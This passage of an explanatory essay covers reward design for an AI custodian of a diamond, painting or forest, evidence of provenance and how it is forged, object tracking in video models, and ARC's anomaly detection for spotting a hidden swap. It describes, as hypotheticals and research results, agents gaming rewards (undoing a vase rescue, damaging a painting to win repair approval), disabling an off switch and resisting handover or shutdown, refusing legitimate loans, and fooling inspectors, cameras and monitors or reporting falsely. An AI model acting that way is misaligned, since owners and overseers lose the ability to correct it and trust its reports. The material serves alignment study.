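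That motive disappears if we compare the world with what would have happened had the AI done nothing, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison can create another motive. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would have broken. Some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A forest warden built the same way might put out a fire, collect its reward and then burn the plot down, because the plot would have burned without it.

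Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures in these tests by asking at each step what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This method has a weakness when the agent is a custodian. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the AI incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an AI runs a museum's climate control and doing nothing would let damp ruin the painting, the AI might incur no penalty for ruining it in some other way.

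Keeping only a fragment of the original may also take the AI less effort. If any surviving part is enough for a continuity score of 1, then one old oak and 999 copies earn the full reward. Scoring the share of today's trees that descend from the original forest prevents this, but it can reward the AI for felling trees. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 trees grew from seed that blew in from outside, so continuity is 0.95 and description is 1.0. If the AI fells those 50, continuity rises to 1. Even if the description score falls to 0.97, the reward rises from 0.95 to 0.97. Dividing by the original 1,000 trees instead of the current number removes this gain, because continuity is 950/1,000 whether or not the AI fells the 50.

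Other people's access also becomes a risk. If lending the painting to another museum carries a 2% chance of a gap in the records, and an inspector would treat the gap as proof of a swap, each loan lowers the AI's expected reward by 0.018. The formula gives no reward for the pleasure of visitors in another city, so the AI refuses every loan. For the same reason, it might resist being switched off or handing the painting over to a new custodian. Krakovna and colleagues found that some of their penalties led an agent to disable its off switch in a test. These penalties compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and counted only losses of reachable states or attainable rewards. Versions that also counted gains did not lead the agent to disable the switch, but they make it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

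Benthall saw the same problem on a larger scale in his first proposal, which was meant to punish any computation that did not build on human history. He warned that this might make the machine needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life. An owner can reduce the incentive to hoard by rewarding access and by scoring an authorised handover as if custody had never changed.

Repair is harder to get right. Suppose a restorer could replace 5% of the faded painting's surface, which would raise its description score from 0.9 to 0.93 and lower its continuity score to 0.95. The reward, which is the product of the two scores, would fall from 0.9 to about 0.88, so the AI would turn the restorer away. A repair raises the reward only if it raises the description score by a larger proportion than it lowers continuity, and here the description score would have to reach about 0.95. The AI might therefore put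 off the work until the damage was severe. If the description score had fallen to 0.6, a repair that raised it to 0.7 would increase the reward despite the same loss of continuity.

The owner could keep the continuity score unchanged after approved repairs, so that the restorer's work would immediately raise the reward from 0.9 to 0.93. But an AI could then damage the painting to get permission to repaint it, much as Light's mad curator planned to break the Madonna's nose and replace it. The exemption should cover only repairs of damage that the AI did not cause and could not reasonably have prevented, and someone other than the AI has to decide which damage qualifies.

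## Evidence of provenance and how it is forged

Whether an AI gains by swapping an original for a replica depends on how likely an inspector is to accept the replica as the original, which depends on the inspector's evidence. Provenance is the true history of a thing's origin and custody. An inspector who arrives afterwards can only infer that history from the evidence that remains.

Some evidence of provenance comes from the object itself, for example from its isotopes, growth defects or genome. Some comes from people or instruments that monitored the object continuously. The rest is records of custody, such as certificates, signed files and logs.

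| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in the object | What kind of process formed it, and whether it differs from an earlier measurement | Which of several similar things it is, and where it has been |
| Continuous observation | That nobody exchanged it while someone was watching | What happened during gaps, and whether the observer saw the object or only an image |
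| Records of custody | Who vouched for it, and when | Whether the object now present is the one in the record |

### What traces can show

Diamonds illustrate both the strength and the weakness of physical traces. Most natural diamonds are type Ia, which cont ​ain clusters of nitrogen atoms that absorb infrared light. Type IIa diamonds contain no nitrogen detectable by infrared absorption. According to Gems & Gemology's *Gem News International* (2026), only 1 or 2% of natural diamonds are type IIa, whereas all colourless laboratory-grown diamonds are either type IIa or a similar type with a little boron. A gemologist can therefore use infrared light to learn a good deal about how a stone may have formed.

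Traces are much less useful for establishing where a particular stone came from. *Methods and Challenges of Establishing the Geographic Origin of Diamonds* (2022) reports that nitrogen content can vary tenfold within one diamond, and that carbon isotope ratios in a single deposit may span the entire worldwide range. Researchers have had some success with trace elements, but JCK's *The Origin of Diamonds Can Be Fingerprinted, Study Shows* explains that the method needs a parcel of stones from one place, preferably 50 or more. It also doesn't work on polished diamonds. The 2022 review concludes that the only definitive way to establish a diamond's origin is to preserve that information from the time of mining.

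Genomes are more informative. If the forest's owner had sampled all 1,000 trees on the anchor date, a laboratory could usually tell whether a new seedling was the offspring of two of them or came from a nursery. But it would struggle to distinguish an oak from a rooted cutting of the same oak, because their genomes are almost identical, so an AI that expected a genetic test would plant cuttings.

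### Diamonds with another stone's number

The Gemological Institute of America (GIA) grades diamonds and gives each one a report number, which a laser can carve on the stone's outer edge. BBC's *How do you know your diamond isn't fake?* cites Andrew Rimmer, whose company makes lasers for marking diamonds, who says that anyone can polish the number off and easily carve another stone's number in its place. A fraudster can therefore look up a valuable diamond's report, find a cheaper stone that resembles it, and carve the report number on the cheaper stone.

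Billie Law, a diamond grader at GIA in Hong Kong, described a careful attempt at substitution in 2018. The laboratory received a diamond of 6.30402 carats with the report number of another that weighed 6.30216 carats, a difference of less than half a milligram. The colour grades matched, and the measurements agreed to within 0.01 mm. The substitute's clarity was one grade better than the original's.

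Infrared absorption showed that the substitute diamond was type IIa and the original type Ia, so they could not be the same stone. The light it gave off under a laser showed that someone had treated the substitute at high pressure and high temperature to improve its colour. A strain pattern ruled out laboratory growth, so the substitute was a natural diamond.

Barrie and Teuthof describe a similar substitute that GIA's Antwerp laboratory received in 2021. It weighed 1.497 carats, against 1.502 for the diamond GIA had graded in 2010. Both stones were internally flawless, so graders had no inclusions (internal marks) to compare. Infrared and laser tests again showed that the stone was a treated type IIa diamond carrying a type Ia diamond's number. Under a microscope, the staff also found the remains of an older GIA inscription that someone had tried to polish away. They used it to find the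 stone in GIA's own files, which showed that the laboratory had examined it in 2013, when it also carried the word "BELLATAIRE", which indicated the treatment.

Rounded to two decimal places, both stones in the first pair weigh 6.30 carats and both in the second weigh 1.50. A forger who had seen only the rounded figures could have matched the exact weights only by luck.

Other cases involved different tests. GIA caught a 1.76-carat laboratory-grown stone inscribed with the report number of a 1.74-carat natural one, partly because the inscription was in the wrong font. National Jeweler reports that graders at HRD Antwerp, another laboratory, examined a treated diamond whose weight, cut and clarity grade all matched the report, but whose inclusions were similar rather than identical. A copy with the right font would pass the font check, and a stone with the same inclusions would pass the inclusion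 check.

| Test | What it revealed | A copy that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Font of the inscription | An engraving that GIA had not made | One with a better engraving |
| Exact weight | Differences that rounding had hidden | One cut to the exact weight |
| Infrared type | Type IIa stones with type Ia numbers | Any type Ia stone |
| Light given off under a laser | Treatment or laboratory growth | An untreated natural stone |
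| Inclusions | A different pattern from the original's | A flawless stone in place of a flawless one |
| GIA's earlier files | The substitute's own past | A stone that no laboratory had examined |

An untreated, flawless type Ia diamond, cut to the right weight and well engraved, might pass every test in the table. Fraudsters have little reason to use one because it would cost about as much as the diamond it imitated. The tests therefore work partly because commercial fakes have to be cheap. An AI that gains from passing off a forgery may not need to save money, so it could use a second real diamond of the same cut.

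Published cases also include only the forgeries that laboratories caught, and some forgers are improving. In early 2026, De Beers scientists reported in Gems & Gemology on a 6.87-carat laboratory-grown diamond that someone had cut to look like an uncut natural crystal. Its faces were flat and polished, without the growth steps and triangular pits of a natural stone. The scientists thought a forger could imitate some of these features by etching but would find it extremely difficult to reproduce them in detail.

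By November, GIA had identified a pink laboratory-grown stone with a deliberately etched surface, according to IDEX's *Pink 6ct Lab Grown Etched to Resemble Natural Rough*. In *«Даже розовый цвет получили»*, the gemologist Anna Minakova writes that the stone even had the triangular pits, and asks how many similar stones have bypassed the laboratories. Growth layers inside this stone and a silicon defect still revealed that it was laboratory-grown.

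Laboratories can also misread traces in genuine stones. Minakova says that in 2021 GIA had to recall about a hundred certificates for rare green diamonds because of doubts that their colour was natural.

### Watching and sealing

Continuous observation can establish provenance when traces can't. If a reliable guard has kept the diamond in sight since the anchor date, it is the original, even if a perfect double exists. But the diamond could be swapped if the guard looks away for just a minute, and the AI may fake the picture that a camera shows the vault's owner. A forest is too large for anyone to watch every tree for fifty years.

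A seal is a cheaper substitute for a guard. The BBC describes a De Beers programme in which small-scale miners in Sierra Leone record where they found each diamond and put it in a coded, tamper-proof bag. Other companies scan stones soon after mining and enter the results in a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard for any one party to alter. Rimmer points out that somebody still has to check that the stone is the one in the ledger. His company's lasers can write a code 0.15 mm beneath a diamond's surface, where polishing is less likely to remove it. But a forger with a similar laser could write the same code inside a second stone.

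An organisation's own records can also be unreliable. In November 2015 the Gemological Institute of America (GIA) offered free checks of recent grading reports after it invalidated some that might have been altered.

### A valid signature on a false picture

Digital signatures can make a record much harder to alter. C2PA, a technical standard for recording where images and other media came from, uses them to attach "content credentials" to a file. A camera with this function works roughly as follows:

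1. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It combines the hash with other information, such as the camera model.
3. It signs the result with a secret key stored in the camera.
4. It attaches a certificate that links the signature to the manufacturer.

Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature against the certificate. A match shows that a device with that key signed exactly this file, but not that the camera was ever pointed at the scene in the picture.

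Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, letting owners request a certificate through its cloud service and load it onto the camera. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. According to Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6 III's memory card, then used the multiple-exposure mode to combine it with a neutral image, such as a black frame. The Z6 III signed the combined picture, so Horshack did not have to break the cryptography.

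Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had certificates could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud. The company then revoked the certificates. The false pictures still passed, because the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made a tool check for revocation, his pictures failed.

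The revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on pictures from that period could no longer serve as proof of provenance. A single flaw could similarly leave a museum that relied on one signing system without evidence for its whole collection.

The owner of the diamond vault could give its cameras signing keys. The AI could not then edit old footage without invalidating the signatures. It could still feed a camera a false image to sign, as Horshack did, or put a replica on the pedestal and let the camera sign an accurate picture of it.

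### Proofs of training

An AI model is harder to authenticate than a diamond, because its parameters are a list of numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using the model's training as evidence of who made it. Training changes the parameters in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a random batch of examples, works out how to reduce the model's error on them, and adjusts the parameters slightly:

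*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η × (gradient of the error on batch *i*)

Here *W*ᵢ is the list of parameters after step *i*, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the parameters and records which examples it used between them. A verifier checks the log by repeating some of the steps. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier accepts a step if the repeated version is within a small distance ε of the saved one.

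Jia and colleagues recognised that many training paths can connect the same starting and final parameters, so a thief who stole a finished model could try to invent a path. They based their scheme's security on the argument that working backwards from the final parameters would take at least as much computation as training did.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged that argument within months. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a group that included the original team, accepted that a counterexample had invalidated the claim about how much computation forgery requires. They also identified further weaknesses and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to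 forgery as an open problem.

Related work shows that one model can have two plausible training histories. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) defines a "forging map", which replaces the examples in a training log but leaves every saved version of the parameters unchanged. If each replacement reproduces its training step to within ε, the original and forged logs are both valid. A company could then produce a valid log that omits someone's medical records, even if it had trained on them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers this kind of replacement as a way to dispute evidence that a model was trained on particular data.

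*The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests that an auditor could try to detect a forged log by running statistical tests on its batches, because examples chosen to produce the right updates may not look like a natural sample. But a forger who knew the tests could try to choose examples that also pass them.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

More recent methods compare two models' behaviour instead of relying on the suspect model's own log. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) is based on the observation that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, usually changes a model only a little. The test gives the suspect and its supposed parent many random prompts and counts how often their outputs agree. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often a set of control models agree with the supposed parent. If the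 suspect agrees significantly more often than the controls do, the test classifies it as a descendant.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of training examples as evidence that one model derives from another. Language models tend to memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. Suppose Alice trained a model on examples in a random order, and Bob is using a model that may derive from hers. If Bob's model has memorized Alice's later examples better than her earlier ones, it probably derives from hers, because an unrelated model's memorization is unlikely to follow her order. This evidence is weaker if Alice could have chosen the order after studying Bob's model, because she could have picked one that fit.

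Neither method would protect an original model from replacement, because a copy of its parameters would pass both tests perfectly, and a history condition might need to exclude such a copy. Such tests may also perform worse when someone is trying to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026), which identifies related models by their answers to special queries, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to detect those queries or change its responses. That assumption is reasonable for finding ordinary derivatives, but a preservation measure has to work against an AI that prepares for the test.

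### One present, several pasts

People who forge diamonds or training logs exploit the fact that two different histories can end in the same present state. When they do, testing that state can't reveal which history occurred. Traces are still useful because most false histories end in a state at least slightly different from the one the claimed history would have produced.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a capable forger changes this. Suppose a test finds some trace in the object:

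odds of a swap afterwards = odds before × P(trace if swapped) / P(trace if not swapped)

The owner initially puts the chance of a swap at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Every original has the trace, but only one ordinary fake in 1,000 does, so finding the trace lowers the odds to 1 to 99,000. If the AI knows about the test and can give every replica the trace, finding it leaves the odds at 1 to 99. Ten more tests that the AI can make every replica pass would not lower them either.

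A forger who controls both the object and its records can in principle imitate any finite set of traces in them, though some traces are very hard to imitate in practice. IDEX's *The Rough Impostor* says that forgers would have to simulate a stone's entire geological history to convince a laboratory that a fake was a natural crystal. An owner can keep some tests secret or store samples to test with instruments that do not exist yet. These precautions help against a forger working from a list of tests, but a copy that was perfect in every detail would pass even tests nobody had thought of.

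The owner is more likely to detect a replacement if whoever made it controls only part of the evidence. Replacing a forest produces lorry tracks, nursery invoices, a pile of timber and perhaps a neighbour who remembers the noise. The AI can make the new trees look right without being able to change the nursery's records.

### Records that someone else already holds

The most useful records are those that someone independent of the AI finalized before the AI had a reason to falsify them. In the 2021 diamond case, the fraudster controlled the stone and its inscription but not GIA's 2013 files. Once the staff had found the old number, further polishing could not change those files.

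Cryptography can fix a record without revealing it. On the anchor date, the owner measures the diamond's inclusions and exact weight, adds a random number *r*, and publishes only the hash

*c* = H(record, *r*)

The AI cannot work out the record from *c*, and the owner cannot later swap in a different record with the same hash. When the owner reveals the record and *r*, anyone can check that they match *c*. A forger who had seen only the diamond's public certificate would have to match details without knowing which ones the owner had recorded.

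A hash chain extends this to a continuing log. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*c*ᵢ = H(recordᵢ, *c*ᵢ₋₁)

Changing an early record changes every later hash. But if the AI keeps the only copy of the log, it can alter the first record and recompute the whole chain. If a newspaper has printed the fiftieth hash, the AI can't rewrite any of the first fifty entries without someone noticing.

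*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a chain to AI training by dividing the training into segments and putting a watermark in each, generated from the hash of the previous segment. The paper reports that forging the evidence takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of producing it honestly. This would deter a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but perhaps not an AI that gains from the forgery in some other way.

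A record committed early can still be false. If a thief had already swapped the diamond when the owner measured it, the hash would preserve an accurate description of a fake. Keeping the measurement secret doesn't prevent a scan-and-rebuild copy either, because the AI can measure the diamond as finely as the owner did and reproduce everything it finds. To detect such a copy, the owner needs evidence of what happened between the first and last measurements.

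Surprise visits can provide some evidence of provenance, especially for things that take a long time to replace. Suppose an AI would need ten days to clear the forest plot and rebuild it. A single visit on a random day of the year has about a 3% chance of falling within those ten days. With 52 independently chosen visits, the chance that at least one does is about 76%. Visitors would have much less to notice if the AI swapped one tree a night, and it could swap a diamond within minutes, between almost any two visits. The forest's owner might do better to check deliveries and timber sales, while the diamond's owner needs a reliable guard or seal.

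Using several observers helps only if the AI cannot deceive them all in the same way. If each of two observers has a 10% chance of missing a swap and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. If both rely on the same camera software and the AI can get past them only by corrupting it, both will miss the swap 10% of the time. An AI that controls the site, the instruments and every copy of the old records could defeat all these checks, and the only remaining evidence of the swap might be the AI's own knowledge of it.

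## What the AI's world model must represent

An AI that plans to swap the diamond has to predict where the original will go and what will take its place, so the difference between the two stones should appear somewhere in its world model. The world model has to track a particular object through time, whether the owner uses that difference to score plans or tries to read it out as evidence. Several recent video models lose track of an object soon after it goes out of sight.

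### Following one diamond

Suppose the original diamond is on the pedestal and a perfect replica is in a drawer. A world model needs five things to check the history condition.

| What the model needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A variable for this diamond, separate from "a diamond" | Exchanging the two stones changes nothing in the model |
| Memory of the diamond while no camera shows it | The diamond drops out of the model when the lights go off |
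| A model of how each stage produces the next | The model has a diamond at noon and a diamond at one o'clock, with nothing to connect them |
| Different representations of staying and being replaced | A quiet night and a swap end in the same internal state |
| Uncertainty about gaps | The model is as confident after a week without cameras as after a second |

The world model must give each stone its own label, such as A or B, and keep that label with the stone when it moves. If the AI puts A in the drawer and B on the pedestal, the model must now record A's location as the drawer, even though the pedestal looks the same as before. The labels would also have to keep referring to the same stones if the AI's ontology changed. For a forest, the model must also record where each new tree came from.

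The effect of a gap can be put in numbers. Suppose the cameras fail for a week, and the chance of a swap is 0.1% for each hour without them. The chance that the original is still on the pedestal at the end is

0.999^168 ≈ 0.85

When the cameras come back on and show a diamond, the figure should stay at 85%, because a perfect replica would look the same. A model that returned to 100% would again be identifying the diamond by its description.

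### A ball that goes out of sight

Object permanence is the expectation that a thing still exists when nobody can see it. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether video models have anything similar. They mainly studied V-JEPA 2. Its encoder turns the visible patches of a clip into features, which are lists of numbers, and its predictor uses these to infer the features of the missing patches.

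The test works as follows:

1. The researchers render two animations of a ball crossing the frame. The two are identical up to a chosen moment, when the ball carries on in one and vanishes in the other.
2. From that moment on, they remove the strip along which the ball travels from the encoder's input.
3. The predictor infers the features of the missing strip.
4. The researchers compare the result with the encoder's features for each complete animation and record which is closer.

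The researchers repeat this for 60 scenes and report how often the prediction is closer to the animation with the ball. Guessing would give 50%, but a model without memory would fill the strip with background and score near zero. They therefore compare the results with a control in which no ball appears.

The middle-sized of the three models scored 92% immediately after the ball disappeared from view and 0% about 0.27 seconds later. The control scored 30% and then 0%. The largest model scored only 17% at the second reading. Scores were higher for a ball that had stopped moving, but from about half a second on, the middle-sized model still placed it in the strip in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible features would have scored 97 or 98%.

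These figures depend partly on how much of the frame is hidden. In the main test, the rest of the frame stayed visible, so the predictor could fill the gap from its surroundings. When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the surroundings, as in the model's original training, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it quickly.

The encoder did much better. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's features for the box whether the ball was inside, with 91 to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The same classifier, applied to the predictor's output in matching scenes, found the ball 2% of the time after half a second and never after that. The encoder thus had information that the predictor barely used. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box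 closed, so this does not show that it could remember the ball from one clip to the next.

Xie and Alanwar also tested Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an NVIDIA model that predicts video piece by piece. They measured how strongly it predicted a ball when a box that held one opened, and compared this with two controls. In the first, the box had never held a ball. In the second, a ball had rolled out of the frame just as the box closed. If the box stayed still, the model predicted a ball more strongly than in either control. If the box had moved, the prediction was stronger than in the first control but not the second. The model apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene without connecting it to the box. A custodian with this weakness might represent that a diamond was in the building but not which case it was in.

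### Training a habit of persistence

Xie and Alanwar trained object permanence into V-JEPA 2's predictor with only 3,000 further steps on animations of balls in boxes. Its score for a ball in a moving box rose from at most 5% to 100% at every delay they tested, up to almost three seconds, while the controls stayed at zero. The same software produced the training animations and the test, so a high score was expected, but the predictor still scored between 85 and 97% with backgrounds from real video.

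The trained predictor had learned to assume that things persist. In another test, the last few frames of the clip showed that the ball was gone, but the predictor still filled it in in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. With the same evidence, that share fell to 5% within 0.8 seconds for a different predictor, which was trained on real video with parts of the picture hidden. The first predictor would be poorly suited to protecting the diamond, because it would still assume that the diamond had been there all night even after the lights came on and showed an empty pedestal.

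Xie and Alanwar came closer to the problem of a swap by adding an artificial coin to videos of real hands that open, close and open again. They first trained a predictor on hands that held a coin and hands that never had one. The predictor learned that a hand that once held a coin still holds it, so it predicted a coin in the reopened hand even if someone had visibly taken the coin away before the hand closed.

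Adding examples of removed coins, and training the encoder as well, corrected this. On eight new clips, the model always predicted that the coin would be there if it had stayed in the hand, and never did if someone had removed it. The results were similar on only four clips of two people whose videos the researchers had kept out of training. The model therefore learned to distinguish staying from removal when the video showed the removal. However, this training lowered its accuracy on IntPhys-2019, a standard test of intuitive physics, to about 30%, well below chance.

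IntPhys is also an unreliable guide to object permanence. It compares a model's surprise at physically impossible videos with its surprise at possible ones. Training on boxes raised the middle-sized model's accuracy from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did similar training without the box exercises. Even training on animations in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%. A designer who chose a model for the vault by its score could therefore get one that does not track hidden objects.

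Xie and Alanwar tested one family of models and a few others, mostly on simple animations. They did not test V-JEPA 2.1 or the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input, which would be closer to what a planning AI needs.

### Keeping count and finding the right cup

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test for video generators, called WROP. Its 300 questions cover permanence and solidity, the principle that solid things do not pass through one another. Each question is a short clip that stops just before something important happens, such as balls coming out of a tunnel, and the model has to generate what happens next. Twenty people compared the continuations from 14 models without knowing which model had made which.

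Some of the failures concern identity. In one task, three coloured balls roll into a tunnel in parallel lanes. Gemini Omni Flash showed four balls coming out, in the wrong lanes. In another, a ball is under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable. After the turntable makes half a turn, that cup is at the back, but Seedance 2.5 showed the front cup being lifted. Because the cups are identical, the right one can be found only by tracking it through the turn, so this task tests numerical identity more directly than the others.

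Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million clips from the programs that also generated the test questions. The model lifted the correct cup and came third, with a rating of 1,680 on a scale where the average is 1,500. Two commercial models tied for first at 1,724. Among models that continue a clip directly instead of making a new version of it, the next best scored 1,457. The training probably helped, but the models also differ in design, and the test questions resembled the training clips. The ratings don't measure how often a model got the physics right, because people compared pairs of clips and also considered how natural the motion looked and how well it matched the written prompt.

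Another line of work represents a video as a set of "slots", variables that each follow one object. Earlier models of this kind update every slot in every frame, so when a ball goes behind a box, the ball's slot may start to describe the box. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) detects when the visual evidence for an object drops, freezes the slot's record of the object's appearance, and keeps estimating where the object is. When the object comes back into view, the slot resumes normal updates.

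In animations where cones cover objects and sometimes carry them off, iSEE returned the hidden object to its own slot 86% of the time, compared with 32% for SlotContrast, the model it builds on. For the longest absences, over about four seconds, iSEE's rate was 77.5% with a fixed camera and 64.2% with a moving one. Both models did worse on real traffic. When cars disappeared behind other road users and came back, iSEE returned them to their old slot 48.4% of the time, compared with 29% for SlotContrast.

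A slot is a good candidate for the variable that stands for "this diamond", but iSEE assigns objects to slots by appearance and predicted position. Paudel and colleagues report that a slot that loses its object can start tracking a similar-looking one. If a thief put a replica where iSEE predicted the diamond would be, iSEE would probably assign the replica to the diamond's slot.

### Why permanence cannot expose a hidden swap

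A model needs object permanence to track what happened to an unseen object. But a model that is very good at predicting that objects persist will also readily identify a replica as the original if the replica appears where and when the original is expected.

Suppose a screen passes in front of the diamond, and someone behind it may have swapped the diamond for a perfect replica. If the video is the same either way, a model that receives only the video can at best estimate how often such swaps occur, however accurately it tracks objects.

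However, the vault's predictor also receives the actions the AI is considering. If one plan leaves the diamond alone and another sends a robot arm behind the screen with a replica, the predictor has different inputs for the two plans, even if it predicts the same images for both. The owner can then ask how the predictor arrived at those images in each case.

### The normal reason

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) follow-up to its vault report, Christiano proposed a test based on this question. The owner begins with many situations in which the diamond looks safe and really is. Researchers look inside the predictor for the normal reason it predicts that the image will stay the same. When a new plan also leads to a picture of a safe diamond, they check whether the same reason still applies.

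Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. Ordinarily, it predicts a constant image because the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light in the same way. If a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy, the image stays the same, but now because the thief studied the diamond and made the copy look like it.

The test also detects a replica that matches the original atom for atom. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. In the swap, a very large disturbance removed the whole arrangement, and the same arrangement ended up on the pedestal only through careful design. The predictor had to calculate the image differently to predict this outcome. The test is therefore close to the idea of immanent causation, because it checks whether the diamond's earlier state produced its later one.

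Christiano offers a toy version based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Suppose one sensor is at (25, 25) and another at (75, 75), and a glider takes 200 steps to get from the first to the second. In every training example, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first because a single glider passes both. But an agent could produce the same readings by sending in two gliders, timed so that one reaches each sensor at the right moment.

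The sensors give the same readings whether one glider passes both or two identical gliders each pass one. The difference is still definite, because anyone who can see the whole grid can follow the pattern from step to step. A method that could not tell one glider from two by studying a predictor's calculations would be unlikely to work for a diamond.

The test can detect a swap only if the predictor represents it. If the predictor does not represent the robot arm exchanging the stones, it will predict a constant image for the normal reason, and the plan will pass. This failure is less likely if the AI is deliberately planning a swap, since it needs a good prediction to carry the swap out. It is more likely if the swap is an accidental result of some other plan, or if the predictor's model of the room is too coarse to include what happens behind the screen.

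### False alarms and two sensors

The test can also flag good behaviour. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training examples, the normal reason it stayed safe is that nobody tried. An AI that stops a thief with a clever new lock keeps the diamond safe for an unfamiliar reason, so the test may flag the lock as readily as a tampered camera.

Christiano suggests using two sensors to separate these cases. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate both report that the diamond is undisturbed. If a lock has stopped the thief, the two reports have a familiar common cause, the diamond's safety. If the thief has interfered with both sensors, the interference explains each report, whether or not the diamond is safe. The test would accept unfamiliar events that affect the sensors through the diamond's safety and reject those that affect them in other ways.

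A replica on the pedestal is a harder case for this method. It reflects light into the camera and presses on the plate, so one object again causes both reports. The method would reject the replica only if the predictor has a variable for this particular diamond, because the replica would then affect the sensors without going through that variable. If the predictor has only a variable for "a diamond on the pedestal", the swap affects the sensors through that variable, just as the lock does, and the method would not reject it.

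A second source of false alarms is that a diamond can look safe for many different reasons, and the owner may not know which ones are bad. In the simplest case, the reasons do not overlap and have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N in training. The owner chooses a small number ε that is larger than the share of training cases that involved tampering or a swap. A set of reasons *S* might then contain all the good ones if

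sum of *p*ₖ over *S* ≥ (1 − ε) × (*p*₁ + … + *p*_N)

The test raises an alarm if any such set fails to account for the new case. Suppose there are 100 equally common reasons and ε is 1%. The owner could leave out any one of them and still have 99% of the total, so every case would trigger an alarm. With ε at 0.5%, the owner can't leave out any of the 100, but must then be confident that fewer than one case in 200 was bad. A forest would be harder to protect this way than a diamond, because it can look healthy for many ordinary reasons, some of them rare, such as regrowth after a fire.

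All this assumes that researchers can find and compare explanations of what a large neural network does. Christiano admitted that his group did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

### Looking for unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection methods flag a case because the model processed it in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried simple statistical versions on the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They did not have the kind of explanation Christiano wanted, so they looked for internal activity that differed from the usual pattern.

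The models first learned to answer correctly when a question came with a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group, such as Bob. The detectors were trained on the models' internal activity on easy questions with names from Alice's group. They were then tested on whether they could pick out the cases with names from Bob's group among harder questions, where all the names were new to them.

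The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random Bob-like case as more unusual than a random Alice-like one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One of the best detectors averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama, even with the advantage of being able to use the unlabelled test questions. On Llama, scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked well across all the models and tasks.

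In an earlier version of the test, all the normal cases used the name Alice and all the unusual ones used the name Bob. Detection was mostly easier then, probably because the detectors were responding to the name. Similarly, a detector for swaps might learn to recognise robot arms and miss a swap that used a trapdoor. Johnston and colleagues think their methods might be useful where little is at stake, but would need to improve before anyone relied on them where the stakes are higher. The models they tested were also not trying to avoid detection.

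In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". Some of his colleagues are still optimistic.

The group now focuses on estimating how a neural network behaves by analysing its parameters instead of running it on samples. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if the model never does so in testing, and to train the model to lower that estimate. This method would not help the vault's owner determine which diamond is on the pedestal unless someone could first define a swap in a form the method could use.

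One part of ARC's plan resembles the problem of provenance. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from watching what it does. If someone had scrambled a network's parameters this way, studying the finished network might be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

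### Knowing, reporting and acting

Even a world model that meets all five requirements would not make an AI honest or careful. The AI could represent the swap correctly and still report that the diamond is safe. It could also report the swap truthfully when asked but carry it out anyway, because its score depends only on the picture.

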